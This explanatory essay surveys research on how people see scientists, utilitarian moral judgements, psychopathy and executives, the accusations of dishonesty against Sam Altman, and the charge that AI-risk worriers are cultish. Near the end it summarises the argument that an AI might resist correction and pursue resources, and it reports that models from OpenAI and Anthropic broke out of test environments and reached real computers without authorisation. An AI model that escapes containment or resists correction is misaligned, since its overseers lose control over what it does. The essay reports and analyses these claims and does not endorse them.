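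Individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern, because only about 38 people judged each label in each study. The rate for atheists fell from 62% to 33% between two studies of the same murder. The rate for scientists varied much less and exceeded the control rate in all five studies of the more disturbing acts.

Rutjens and Heine explain the pattern with moral foundations theory, which separates concerns that protect individuals (care and fairness) from concerns that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). On their account, people expect scientists to break taboos but not to be cruel or unfair. Serial murder doesn't fit this account neatly, because it also severely harms individuals. Perhaps participants linked scientists with bizarre acts but not with everyday nastiness.

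The eighth study was meant to address that objection. Participants were told that "John" was either a scientist or a sports fan, then answered a questionnaire about moral values as they thought he would. They expected the scientist to care less than the sports fan about loyalty, authority and purity, but equally about harm and fairness. That supports the theory, but some of the gap may come from what people think of sports fans. Loyalty showed by far the largest difference, and one of the questions was about being a team player.

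When the researchers asked for opinions openly, scientists did rather well. In the ninth study, 111 people rated several groups from 0 to 100. Scientists scored 72 for trustworthiness, against 57 for a "regular person" and 39 for lawyers. They scored 17 for being "a cheat", half the regular person's 34. They also scored higher than a regular person for being "like a robot" (44 against 28) and for lacking emotions (43 against 27). Still, 44 is below the middle of the scale, so on average participants leaned against seeing scientists as like robots.

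Coldness alone cannot explain the link with murder. Participants thought lawyers were colder than scientists and far less trustworthy, but the earlier studies did not find as strong an association between lawyers and murder. The tenth study, with 226 people, suggests another explanation. Participants thought that scientists, more than any other group, valued knowledge and curiosity above doing the right thing, as Frankenstein did. People who held this view more strongly were somewhat more likely to make the mistake about scientists, but the correlation was very weak (0.15).

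Participants in the same study also rated how "mad", "bad" and "dangerous" each group could be. They did not think scientists were more likely to be mad than other people, and they thought them less likely to be bad. They rated scientists as potentially more dangerous than atheists and ordinary people, although the difference from ordinary people fell just short of statistical significance. Only people who had made the mistake about scientists rated them as more dangerous. Participants liked scientists best of all the groups.

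Rutjens and Heine conclude that people see scientists as capable of immoral conduct, but not as inherently immoral. They also suggest that people may think of "scientist" as a broad category, with Marie Curie at one end and a lunatic fringe at the other. If so, even that conclusion may be too strong, because someone choosing a label for a very strange criminal might pick "scientist" without thinking badly of most scientists.

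The samples are another weakness. Mechanical Turk workers are better educated and more liberal than Americans as a whole, and Rutjens and Heine suspect, but did not test, that a representative sample would judge scientists more harshly. All the characters in the stories were men, and none was an AI researcher.

### Who employs the scientist

Six years later, two of the same researchers returned to the contradiction between trust and suspicion. Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine (2022), in *The (im-)moral scientist?*, thought that the questions asked and the kind of scientist might both matter. In March 2018 they asked 140 students in Amsterdam to rate a typical scientist on a scale from 1 to 7. Half the students then rated a university scientist, and the other half rated one in the pharmaceutical industry.

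| Rating | Typical scientist | University scientist | Pharmaceutical scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.83 | 6.20 | 5.93 |
| Morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) | 5.10 | 5.74 | 4.12 |
| Sociability (likeable, warm, friendly) | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.42 |
| Cares about harm to others | not asked | 5.11 | 3.88 |
| Follows own curiosity | not asked | 6.30 | 5.40 |

The scientist's employer had a large effect on how moral the scientist seemed, but little effect on how competent. The typical scientist was rated closer to the industry scientist on competence and sociability, but slightly closer to the university scientist on morality. Rutjens and colleagues suggest from these ratings that people think of the typical scientist as someone working for commercial gain, which seems too strong given the morality result.

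The result may not extend to AI, since university students may well favour university scientists and drug companies have a reputation of their own. If it does, it matters a lot, because the best-known AI systems come from companies. People who associate AI scientists with OpenAI, for example, may be judging the company as much as the scientists.

In the second study, in December 2018, whether people rated scientists above or below ordinary citizens depended on the question. Each of 247 American online workers rated a typical citizen and either a typical scientist or a typical novelist. They considered the scientist more "moral" than the citizen (5.30 against 4.93), but thought the scientist cared less about harm to others (4.21 against 5.09) and about justice (4.71 against 5.23).

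This also contradicts part of the 2016 result, in which people saw scientists as different from others only on loyalty, authority and purity. In the newer study, people saw them as worse on care and fairness too. The two studies used different comparison groups and questions, so it isn't clear which result is right. It is now less certain than it seemed in 2016 that people see scientists as taboo-breakers who care as much as anyone else.

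Rutjens and colleagues asked participants to name three prominent scientists, and the most common answers were Albert Einstein, Stephen Hawking and Marie Curie. Participants rated the first scientist they thought of as warmer than the typical scientist (4.90 against 4.07) and more concerned about harm. But only 54% could name three scientists correctly, compared with 88% of those asked for three novelists. The researchers suggest that people who know few scientists judge them by what a scientist might do, including what scientists do in films. The scoring rules gave half marks for people with some connection to science who are famous for something else, such as Elon Musk.

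People see computer scientists somewhat differently from other scientists. Gligorić and colleagues surveyed 1,441 people in Britain and the United States about dozens of scientific occupations. In the first British ratings, scientists averaged 5.88 out of 7 for competence, 5.20 for morality and 4.61 for sociability. Computer scientists and data scientists formed a group that people considered about average in competence and less sociable than other scientists. The study appeared just before ChatGPT, so the ratings don't measure how the public reacted to recent AI systems.

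In the Annenberg results, people credit AI scientists with more ability than goodness and rate them below scientists in general. A stereotype about all scientists can explain the first finding but not the second, because it should lower ratings of both groups. Something more specific must explain the second, such as the companies involved, the image of computing, or fear of AI itself. The experiments make the first two explanations plausible but did not test any of the three on AI scientists.

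People can evidently hold an old-fashioned picture of scientists without thinking much worse of them. *Stereotypes and social evaluations of scientists are related to different antecedents* (2024) measured the standard image (white, male) separately from judgements of character, in two studies with 1,091 people. The two were only slightly correlated, and the judgements of character predicted trust in scientists.

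### Sacrificing one to save many

The stereotype of the cold scientist includes a readiness to treat people as numbers. Psychologists study this readiness with dilemmas in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. They call an answer utilitarian if it accepts the harm, and deontological if it rejects the harm because some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The labels describe single answers, so someone who gives a utilitarian answer does not necessarily hold a utilitarian philosophy.

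*The utilitarian scientist* (2019) describes studies in which 783 American online workers guessed how scientists and other groups would resolve moral dilemmas. They thought scientists were more likely to choose the utilitarian option, apparently because they considered scientists more competent. When a utilitarian choice seemed appropriate, participants trusted scientists more than other groups and were less inclined to dehumanize them.

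People seem to associate calculation with ability. In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people inferred competence from utilitarian answers to moral questions and warmth from deontological ones. They also expected competent people to give utilitarian answers and warm people to give deontological ones. So a reputation for cleverness could make someone seem colder before they say anything about morality.

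The best-known evidence that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save many comes from the psychologist Jim Everett and his colleagues. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber et al., 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 people. ("Consequentialist" is their word for utilitarian.) In one dilemma, Amy could discover a vaccine by injecting lab assistants with the candidate substances, which would kill someone but save many others. Participants read another person's opinion about what Amy should do and then judged that person.

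In the fourth study, participants rated the moral character of people who endorsed the injections at 4.48 out of 7, compared with 5.48 for people who rejected them. Endorsers also seemed less warm and less loyal, but equally competent. Participants thought endorsers' motives were far more strategic (5.38 against 2.43) but just as altruistic, so someone willing to sacrifice an assistant came across as calculating but not indifferent to others. Endorsers' moral rating was still above the midpoint of 4, so participants thought less highly of them without finding them immoral.

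The distrust also affected behaviour. In the third study, participants played a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate and can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. 73% cooperated with a partner who had refused the sacrifice in a dilemma of this kind, and 57% with one who had accepted it.

Everett and colleagues also studied a gentler side of utilitarianism, the idea that everyone's welfare matters equally, including strangers'. Two of their stories involve no deliberate harm. In one, a grandmother called Susan wins $2,000 and can either pay for her grandson's car repairs or give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets. In the other, an engineer can either spend a weekend with a lonely mother or rebuild houses for flood victims.

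Participants in this first study thought a person who helped strangers was just as moral as one who helped family (5.93 and 5.91), but much less loyal (4.64 against 6.55) and a worse friend or spouse. They considered the two equally suitable as a boss, and the one who helped strangers more suitable as a political leader. The advantage as a leader did not reappear in the third or fourth study, and in the fourth the person who helped strangers scored slightly lower for moral character. People seem to accept impartiality more readily in public life than in a friend or spouse.

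More recent work casts doubt on the general claim about distrust. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) analysed the answers of 930 North Americans to versions of one dilemma. A doctor at a military hospital can divert leaking gas from a room full of patients into a room with a single soldier. Participants learned what a partner thought of this, rated their trust in the partner from 1 to 5, and chose how many of 10 credits to give them. The credits given would triple, and the partner could return any amount or keep them all.

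Whether the partner agreed with them mattered most. Participants who favoured diverting the gas rated a partner who also favoured it 1.22 points higher than one who refused. Participants who opposed diverting it rated the utilitarian partner about 0.79 points lower than the one who refused (1.22 minus an interaction effect of 2.01). Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so on average the sample trusted utilitarians more, the opposite of the usual result. Everett and colleagues had mostly used dilemmas in which the majority refused the sacrifice, and Bostyn and colleagues think this may explain why the results differ.

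However, it would not be safe to generalise from one hospital. The design may also have exaggerated the effect of agreement, because participants gave their own view of each dilemma only after saying how much they trusted the partner, and some may have adjusted their view to match. The researchers excluded 470 of their 1,400 participants, mostly because of a confusing comprehension question, although nearly all the results were the same with everyone included.

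The impression people form of someone who gives utilitarian answers is a poor guide to how that person behaves. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) found that people expected those who refused to sacrifice someone to be more generous and trustworthy in economic games than they really were. Everett and colleagues also found no evidence that refusers were more cooperative overall. Whether people who give utilitarian answers tend to have psychopathic traits is a separate question.

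### Weighing billions of lives

None of these experiments measured attitudes toward people who warn that AI could end humanity, or toward effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and some of whom work on existential risk. Applying the results to either group is an inference, though a tempting one, because existential-risk thinkers often reason with very large numbers. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average (1% of about 8 billion), and a longtermist would also count everyone who might live later. Someone who argues this way probably seems more clever than kind.

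It is less clear that people would distrust someone who wants to reduce AI risk for accepting a sacrifice. Most proposals ask companies to slow down or take precautions, which doesn't require killing anyone. But critics can make the same policy sound like a sacrifice. An accelerationist who expects AI to cure diseases can call a long pause a decision to let today's patients die for the sake of people who may never exist. A supporter of the pause can reply that the companies are risking everyone's life for those cures. Listeners will probably think worse of whichever side they believe is willing to do harm.

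The choice between family and strangers is a closer match for longtermism, which asks people to care about strangers who are not yet born. If those results carry over, longtermists would mainly seem less loyal, and their perceived fitness for public roles would suffer much less. Extinction would also kill everyone's children and grandchildren, so people can oppose it out of concern for their own families, without doing any arithmetic. A warning about people now alive should therefore sound less cold than one about trillions of future people.

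Saving more lives may not earn much extra trust. Bostyn and colleagues varied how many patients the doctor could save. Among participants who favoured diverting the gas, a utilitarian partner's advantage was 1.13 points with three patients and 1.31 with ten. That difference is small compared with the effect of agreeing with the partner, and extrapolating from ten lives to eight billion would be rash.

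The dilemmas also remove the uncertainty of real warnings. The experimenter guarantees that the gas will harm the patients and that diverting it will save them, but nobody can guarantee that AI will kill everyone or that a particular policy would prevent it. A listener who accepts the danger may consider the warning responsible. One who rejects it sees someone asking for sacrifices to solve an imaginary problem, and may well decide that this person is deluded. Experiments on sacrifice measure whether someone seems cold or untrustworthy, but not whether they seem mad.

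## Is there evidence behind the charge of psychopathy?

Psychologists most often measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed in his work with prisoners. A trained rater usually interviews the person, reads their records and marks each of 20 traits as absent (0), partly present (1) or definitely present (2), so totals run from 0 to 40. *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* lists the traits. They include emotional and interpersonal traits, such as superficial charm, pathological lying, manipulation and lack of remorse, and traits related to how the person lives, such as impulsiveness, irresponsibility and living off other people.

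Psychopathic traits vary widely, even among prisoners. The 811 men in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* scored from 3.2 to 38, with an average of 22.3. Researchers commonly set the cut-off for psychopathy at 30, but Scandinavian studies have used 25, so a man who scores 27 could count as a psychopath in one study but not in another. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* describes psychopathy as dimensional, which means there is no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else, and the cut-off is a convention like the one for high blood pressure.

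Colleagues who call an executive a liar and a manipulator are describing two of the 20 items, worth at most four points. Someone who got full marks on all eight emotional and interpersonal traits and zero on everything else would score 16, just over half the cutoff of 30. Researchers disagree about how much the lifestyle items should count, because a callous person with a good career may never have lived chaotically or broken the law, but no test treats dishonesty alone as psychopathy.

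Even trained raters, who are supposed to consider how a person has behaved over a lifetime, don't always agree. *Predicting Institutional Violence* reports that agreement between raters working outside research settings has ranged from poor (0.45, where 1 is perfect) to excellent (above 0.9).

Someone who calls a boss a sociopath in anger usually means that the boss lied to them or hurt them and didn't seem to mind. That may be true, and a good reason not to work for the boss again. But the judgment comes from one relationship, often one that ended badly, and the speaker rarely knows how the boss treats friends or behaved at school.

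### The Goldwater rule

In 1964 *Fact* magazine asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the magazine approached 12,356 psychiatrists and 2,417 replied. Of these, 1,189 declared Goldwater unfit, about half of those who replied but under 10% of those asked. The medical director of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) had warned the editor that the answers would not be valid without a thorough clinical examination, but the magazine published them anyway. Goldwater sued for defamation and won.

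The American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater rule in 1973. It bars psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and been given permission to speak. The association gives three reasons: people should consent to psychiatric evaluation, an opinion without an examination departs from proper method, and armchair diagnoses can stigmatise people with a mental illness. Ezra Griffith, a psychiatrist who defended the rule in PsychiatryOnline, argued that opinions based on television appearances are unethical and "factually uncertain".

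Critics think the Goldwater Rule silences the people best placed to warn the public. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) says it conflicts with a psychiatrist's right to speak out of conscience about the stability of people in high office. *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (2017) argues that its wording is ambiguous. If the rule covers only comments to the media, the principle behind it looks weak, but a rule covering all comments would be hard to reconcile with psychiatrists' work for courts and intelligence agencies, which sometimes involves giving an opinion on someone they have never met.

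The critics could also point out that an interview is not always necessary. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* notes that raters can score the Psychopathy Checklist reliably from comprehensive institutional files alone. This weakens the APA's second reason somewhat, but it doesn't help anyone diagnose an executive from the news, because a magazine profile covers the events that made the person worth profiling rather than the personal history that a prison file is meant to cover.

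The rule binds only APA members. Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* explains that other professions can set their own standards, and a former colleague or a headline writer has no such code. The best argument for an exception is that a disturbed leader could harm millions of people, and this plausibly applies to AI executives too, since the public cannot vote them out. But a board that thinks its chief executive is lying to it can dismiss that person without a diagnosis, as OpenAI's board did.

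### What colleagues said about Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back in charge within a week. In April 2026 the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?", Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long investigation of these events and of Altman's earlier career. They had interviewed more than 100 people.

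The strongest material is about 70 pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled with colleagues for the board. Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks* quotes one memo, which opens with a list of things Altman allegedly did consistently, starting with "Lying". The memos concern specific incidents that somebody could check. In one incident, according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, Altman played down the need for a safety approval and cited OpenAI's top lawyer. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, asked the lawyer, who was "confused where sam got that impression".

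These papers show that in 2023, before any of them had a court case to win, senior colleagues thought Altman was deceiving them. They are weaker evidence that he was, since Sutskever chose what to include and compiled them to persuade the board. An exchange like the one with the lawyer could also come from a misunderstanding, so its importance depends on how many similar exchanges there were.

Other accusations rest on what people remember. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, wrote private notes about a 2019 investment deal with Microsoft. In *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath*, Landymore relates Amodei's claim that he found a provision cancelling his main safety demand, and that Altman denied it was there even after Amodei read it aloud. Slashdot's extracts also include an allegation that groups of senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, twice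 asked the board to remove him. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, reportedly told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time" there. Y Combinator's leadership has said that it did not fire Altman but asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

Some former colleagues repeated their complaints under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever confirmed writing of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that the board had acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause. Tasha McCauley, another former member, spoke of "a toxic culture of lying", according to The Ringer (2026).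 The Standard's *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* reported that Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people.

Several of these witnesses had reasons to dislike Altman. Musk owns a competing AI company, Sutskever and Amodei left to start their own, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned. But the Loopt complaints predate OpenAI by years, and it would be odd for people in three organisations to invent much the same fault. I don't think this proves any particular lie, but it makes the general complaint hard to dismiss as rivalry.

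The jury sided with OpenAI only because Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman was dishonest.

The closest thing to an official finding is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety had not prompted the firing. It said the board had acted within its powers, but without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then unanimously backed him. The review counts in Altman's favour, though a committee of OpenAI's own board commissioned it and released only a summary.

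Altman disputes the picture of him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. After the article appeared, and hours after an attack on his home, he wrote a blog post, excerpted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. In it he described himself as "a flawed person" and "conflict-averse", said he had handled the old board badly, and apologised to people he had hurt. He also called the article "incendiary", but later withdrew this as a "bad word choice", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

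People on a call after the firing remember Altman saying "I can't change my personality" when the board pressed him about deception. A board member took the remark to mean that he lied and was not going to stop. Altman says he doesn't recall it, and attributes the criticism to his avoiding conflict. His explanation deserves to be taken seriously, because someone who hates conflict may tell each person what they want to hear, and the contradictory promises would produce many of the same complaints as calculated deceit. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what he felt about the people he misled. A public apology is little help, because a remorseful person and a manipulative one would both make it.

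Altman also has defenders. Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'* notes that some colleagues in the investigation credited him with OpenAI's rapid growth and called him highly effective. The 2023 staff letter is also evidence of support, although employees had money at stake in the company's survival, and Sutskever testified that he signed it to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Sue Yoon, a former board member, told the New Yorker that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain", but she thought he was so caught up in his self-belief that he lost touch with the real world.

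### From "almost" to a flat label

Two people quoted in the investigation used the word "sociopath" or a similar term. An unnamed board member said Altman combined a strong wish to be liked with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving someone. The board member qualified the claim with "almost" and was describing one kind of behaviour, not his whole character.

The other was Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who joined Y Combinator's first group of founders alongside Altman in 2005 and died in 2013, before OpenAI existed. Swartz did use the word, according to a friend, who recalled him saying, "He is a sociopath. He would do anything." The friend's account of this private conversation was published 13 years later, and Swartz cannot explain what he meant or what he had seen.

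Landymore's article in Futurism was headlined "Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath". Landymore writes that, according to a board member, Altman was "a literal 'sociopath'", but then quotes the board member saying "almost". Swartz, the only person quoted in the article using the noun "sociopath", was never inside OpenAI. A trade publication dropped "almost" from the quotation and attributed the label to the New Yorker's investigation rather than to one of its sources.

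The claim also grew in other ways. Information Age wrote that "several employees at OpenAI" had called Altman sociopathic, though neither of the two people quoted was an employee. Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future* reports that Farrow said more than one source had used the word unprompted, so "several" may be fair, but "employees" seems to be an addition. Information Age also put the number of interviews at more than 200, perhaps by confusing them with Amodei's notes, which ran to more than 200 pages.

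Other editors avoided the exaggeration. Tom's Guide kept "almost" in its headline. Semafor's headline, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), used no clinical word and was closer to what the investigation was about.

Readers took the diagnosis further. One Slashdot commenter wrote that "sociopath" was definitely the right word. Another rejected the board member's claim that the two traits rarely occur together and argued that they point to narcissistic personality disorder, but acknowledged that only a qualified professional can judge the criteria. A third thought Amodei might be worse than Altman and merely looked less like a sociopath. If looking less like a sociopath counts as a warning sign, it is hard to see what evidence could disprove the charge.

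There is also a political objection to judging executives' characters. Aronoff (2026) argued in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that it suits technology executives when people discuss their morals instead of regulating their companies. Farrow made the related point to Couric that economic incentives drive the behaviour and oversight has not kept up. Character still matters when one person has unusual power, but a rule requiring outside safety checks would protect people whether the chief executive was callous, conflict-averse or honest.

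### Are many chief executives psychopaths?

The evidence is weak that chief executives are especially likely to be psychopaths, a claim TechSpot repeated in its report on young people's distrust. One popular source is Kevin Dutton's book *The Wisdom of Psychopaths* (2012), which ranked chief executive first among occupations for psychopathy, journalist sixth and clergy eighth. The ranking came from an online survey that anyone could take.

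Academic studies are better, but few examined chief executives. *Disordered Personalities at Work* (Board and Fritzon, 2005) compared 39 senior British managers with patients at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. The managers scored at least as high as the patients on some traits, including narcissism, but lower on those linked to aggression and lawbreaking. The study is often cited as evidence of psychopaths in the boardroom, but it measured personality disorders rather than psychopathy, and its sample was too small to estimate how common either is among managers.

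The figure of about 4% comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare. They applied the Psychopathy Checklist to 203 corporate professionals whose companies had chosen them for management training. Eight of them, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more. The 203 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 8%. Hare has warned against applying the result to managers in general or to chief executives.

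In the same study, colleagues gave people with more psychopathic traits higher ratings for communication and strategic thinking, but lower ratings for teamwork, management and overall performance. So such people may impress a company enough to get promoted without being good at the job.

The claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath dates from 2016, when Nathan Brooks, Fritzon and Simon Croom announced that 21% of 261 professionals had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits. The claim was wrong because those professionals worked in supply-chain management and were not a sample of chief executives. The journal reportedly retracted the team's paper afterwards, but that alone does not show that the 21% figure was wrong, since journals also retract papers for copied text or procedural faults.

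The result also depends on the test. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies of more than 11,000 people. They estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths when all the measures are pooled, but only 1.2% by the Psychopathy Checklist. Comparing a high figure for managers from one test with a low figure for the public from another can therefore make psychopathy look several times more common in business than it is. The researchers also found higher rates in samples from business organisations than in the general community. But those samples included procurement and supply professionals, so the finding may rest partly on the same disputed data.

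*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 92 samples by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, examined whether people with more psychopathic traits are more likely to become leaders and whether they lead well. The correlation with becoming a leader was about 0.07. If half of all people became leaders, roughly 53 or 54 of every 100 people in the more psychopathic half would do so, against 46 or 47 in the other half. Leaders with more psychopathic traits were slightly less effective, with a correlation of about -0.04. The tendency to become leaders seems to be real, but it is far too small to support the idea that psychopaths run most companies.

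The available data on technology founders cover ordinary personality traits, not psychopathy. *Founder Personality and Entrepreneurial Outcomes* (Freiberg and Matz, 2023) estimated the traits of 10,541 founders from their social media posts and compared them with how their start-ups fared. Contrary to the stereotype, founders who seemed more agreeable, meaning kind and cooperative, were more likely to raise a first round of funding. Agreeableness made no difference to later success. However, a charming manipulator would presumably also write agreeable posts. *The Impact of Founder Personalities on Startup Success* (McCarthy et al., 2023), which covered more than 21,000 start-ups, found that successful founders tended to be adventurous, energetic and less modest than other people. No published study appears to have assessed the heads of AI companies.

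Suppose such a study found that 4% of AI executives were psychopaths. An executive picked at random would still have a 96% chance of not being one, or a 79% chance if the rate were 21%. Judging a particular executive requires evidence about that person as well as the group rate. Raising the probability from 4% to 50% would take evidence 24 times as likely to turn up for a psychopath as for anyone else. Complaints from former colleagues that an executive lied are far weaker evidence than that, because many executives without the disorder attract them too.

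### Psychopathic traits and sacrificing one to save many

Existential-risk thinkers face a different version of the charge, the suspicion that people who calculate with billions of lives feel nothing for any of them. Some research seems to support it. In *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011), Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave 208 students personality questionnaires and dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Students who were more willing to kill the one scored higher on psychopathic traits, on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and on a sense that life is meaningless.

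These were students with somewhat higher scores on a questionnaire, and Bartels and Pizarro did not conclude that utilitarians are psychopaths. They were criticizing other researchers for treating the utilitarian answer as the correct one. They pointed out that if it were correct, the best moral reasoners would include some people with antisocial traits.

Studies of offenders have produced mixed results. *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong But Don't Care* (Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, 2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as other people did. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment in Psychopathy* (Michael Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) found that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to endorse direct, personal harm. Both studies were small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Julia Marshall,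 Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld, 2018) combined the research and found only a small link between psychopathy and moral judgement.

The main reply is that such a dilemma cannot reveal why someone accepts the sacrifice. They may care deeply about the five who would otherwise die, or they may not mind killing. Guy Kahane and colleagues tested whether the answers reflect concern for everyone's welfare in *'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good* (2015). People who favoured the sacrifice were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business, gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. A real utilitarian would think that people should make sacrifices themselves to help distant strangers, but these people were no more inclined than others to think so.

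In *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Bertram Gawronski and colleagues varied the dilemmas. In some versions the harm outweighed the benefit, and in some the moral rule required action instead of forbidding it. They compared the answers to estimate separately how much people cared about outcomes, how much they cared about rules, and whether they preferred to do nothing. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to the rules, which in an ordinary dilemma produces a utilitarian answer even from someone with no particular interest in saving lives.

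*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) then introduced a questionnaire that separately measures willingness to sacrifice people and impartial concern for everyone. The two were only weakly related. People with stronger psychopathic traits tended to be more willing to sacrifice others and to have less impartial concern.

For existential-risk thinkers, impartial concern is more relevant than endorsement of sacrifice. A longtermist who cares about people not yet born expresses the kind of concern associated with lower psychopathy scores. One who thinks it would be right to kill innocent people to protect future people endorses sacrifice as well, and critics have good reason to ask which position a particular thinker holds.

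## Why are people who warn of AI catastrophe called mad or cultish?

The fear that AI could kill everyone rests on an argument, and anyone who calls the fear mad should say which step they find unreasonable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the argument roughly as follows. It is hard to tell a machine exactly what people want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. A system with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources, because doing so helps it achieve that goal (this is called instrumental convergence). An AI that can improve AI may quickly become far more capable than people. If people then notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it may resist, and it may be able to win.

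Experts dispute each of these steps, but none of the steps requires the AI to be conscious or to hate anybody. The conclusion still sounds like the plot of a film, and many critics have judged the people who believe it without addressing the steps that lead to it.

### The cult charge

The best-known version of the cult accusation comes from Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote it because, he said, a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. The essay calls worry about AI risk a cult. Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* quotes his claim that it had attracted "not just fringe characters" but also industry experts and wealthy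 donors, including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. Andreessen also complained that the believers offer no testable hypothesis, which he said justified questioning their motives.

*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another investment firm, Point Nine, objected that Andreessen was psychoanalysing people instead of answering them. On the substance, he argued that AI has no goals and will not want to kill anyone "because it's not alive". This argument is weak, because a chess program isn't alive either and still plays to win. *Why AI may not save the world* adds that nobody knows what happens inside large language models, and that Hinton and Bengio are among those who think AI could develop goals of its own.

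The complaint that the theory cannot be tested is stronger. Nobody can run an experiment in which AI wipes out humanity, and "you can't prove it won't happen" is a poor argument. But parts of the theory can be tested, such as the prediction that capable systems will get around restrictions that stand in their way. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. Those incidents killed nobody and do not show that later ones will, but they fit the worriers' account better than Andreessen's.

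Some of the movement's habits look cultish from outside. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where online video makers were learning how to warn the public. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, told them that outsiders don't understand words like "mesa-optimizers". His opening line to strangers in bars and airports is "I think we might all die." There are also actual sects close to the movement. One is the Zizians, a group that broke away from the rationalist community and that police have linked to several killings. Much of the worry about AI took shape in the rationalist community, an online and Bay Area network devoted to clearer thinking.

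Cults normally enforce agreement, but people who worry about AI disagree on major questions. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of AI experts, found that most of the safety researchers wanted AI that outperforms humans "eventually, but not soon", so they were not united against building it. People in the movement also criticise one another in public. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in it risk being "too cozy with AI companies". The Zizians are a good reason to worry about the fringes of the rationalist community, but they are not representative of people like Geoffrey Hinton who warn about AI.

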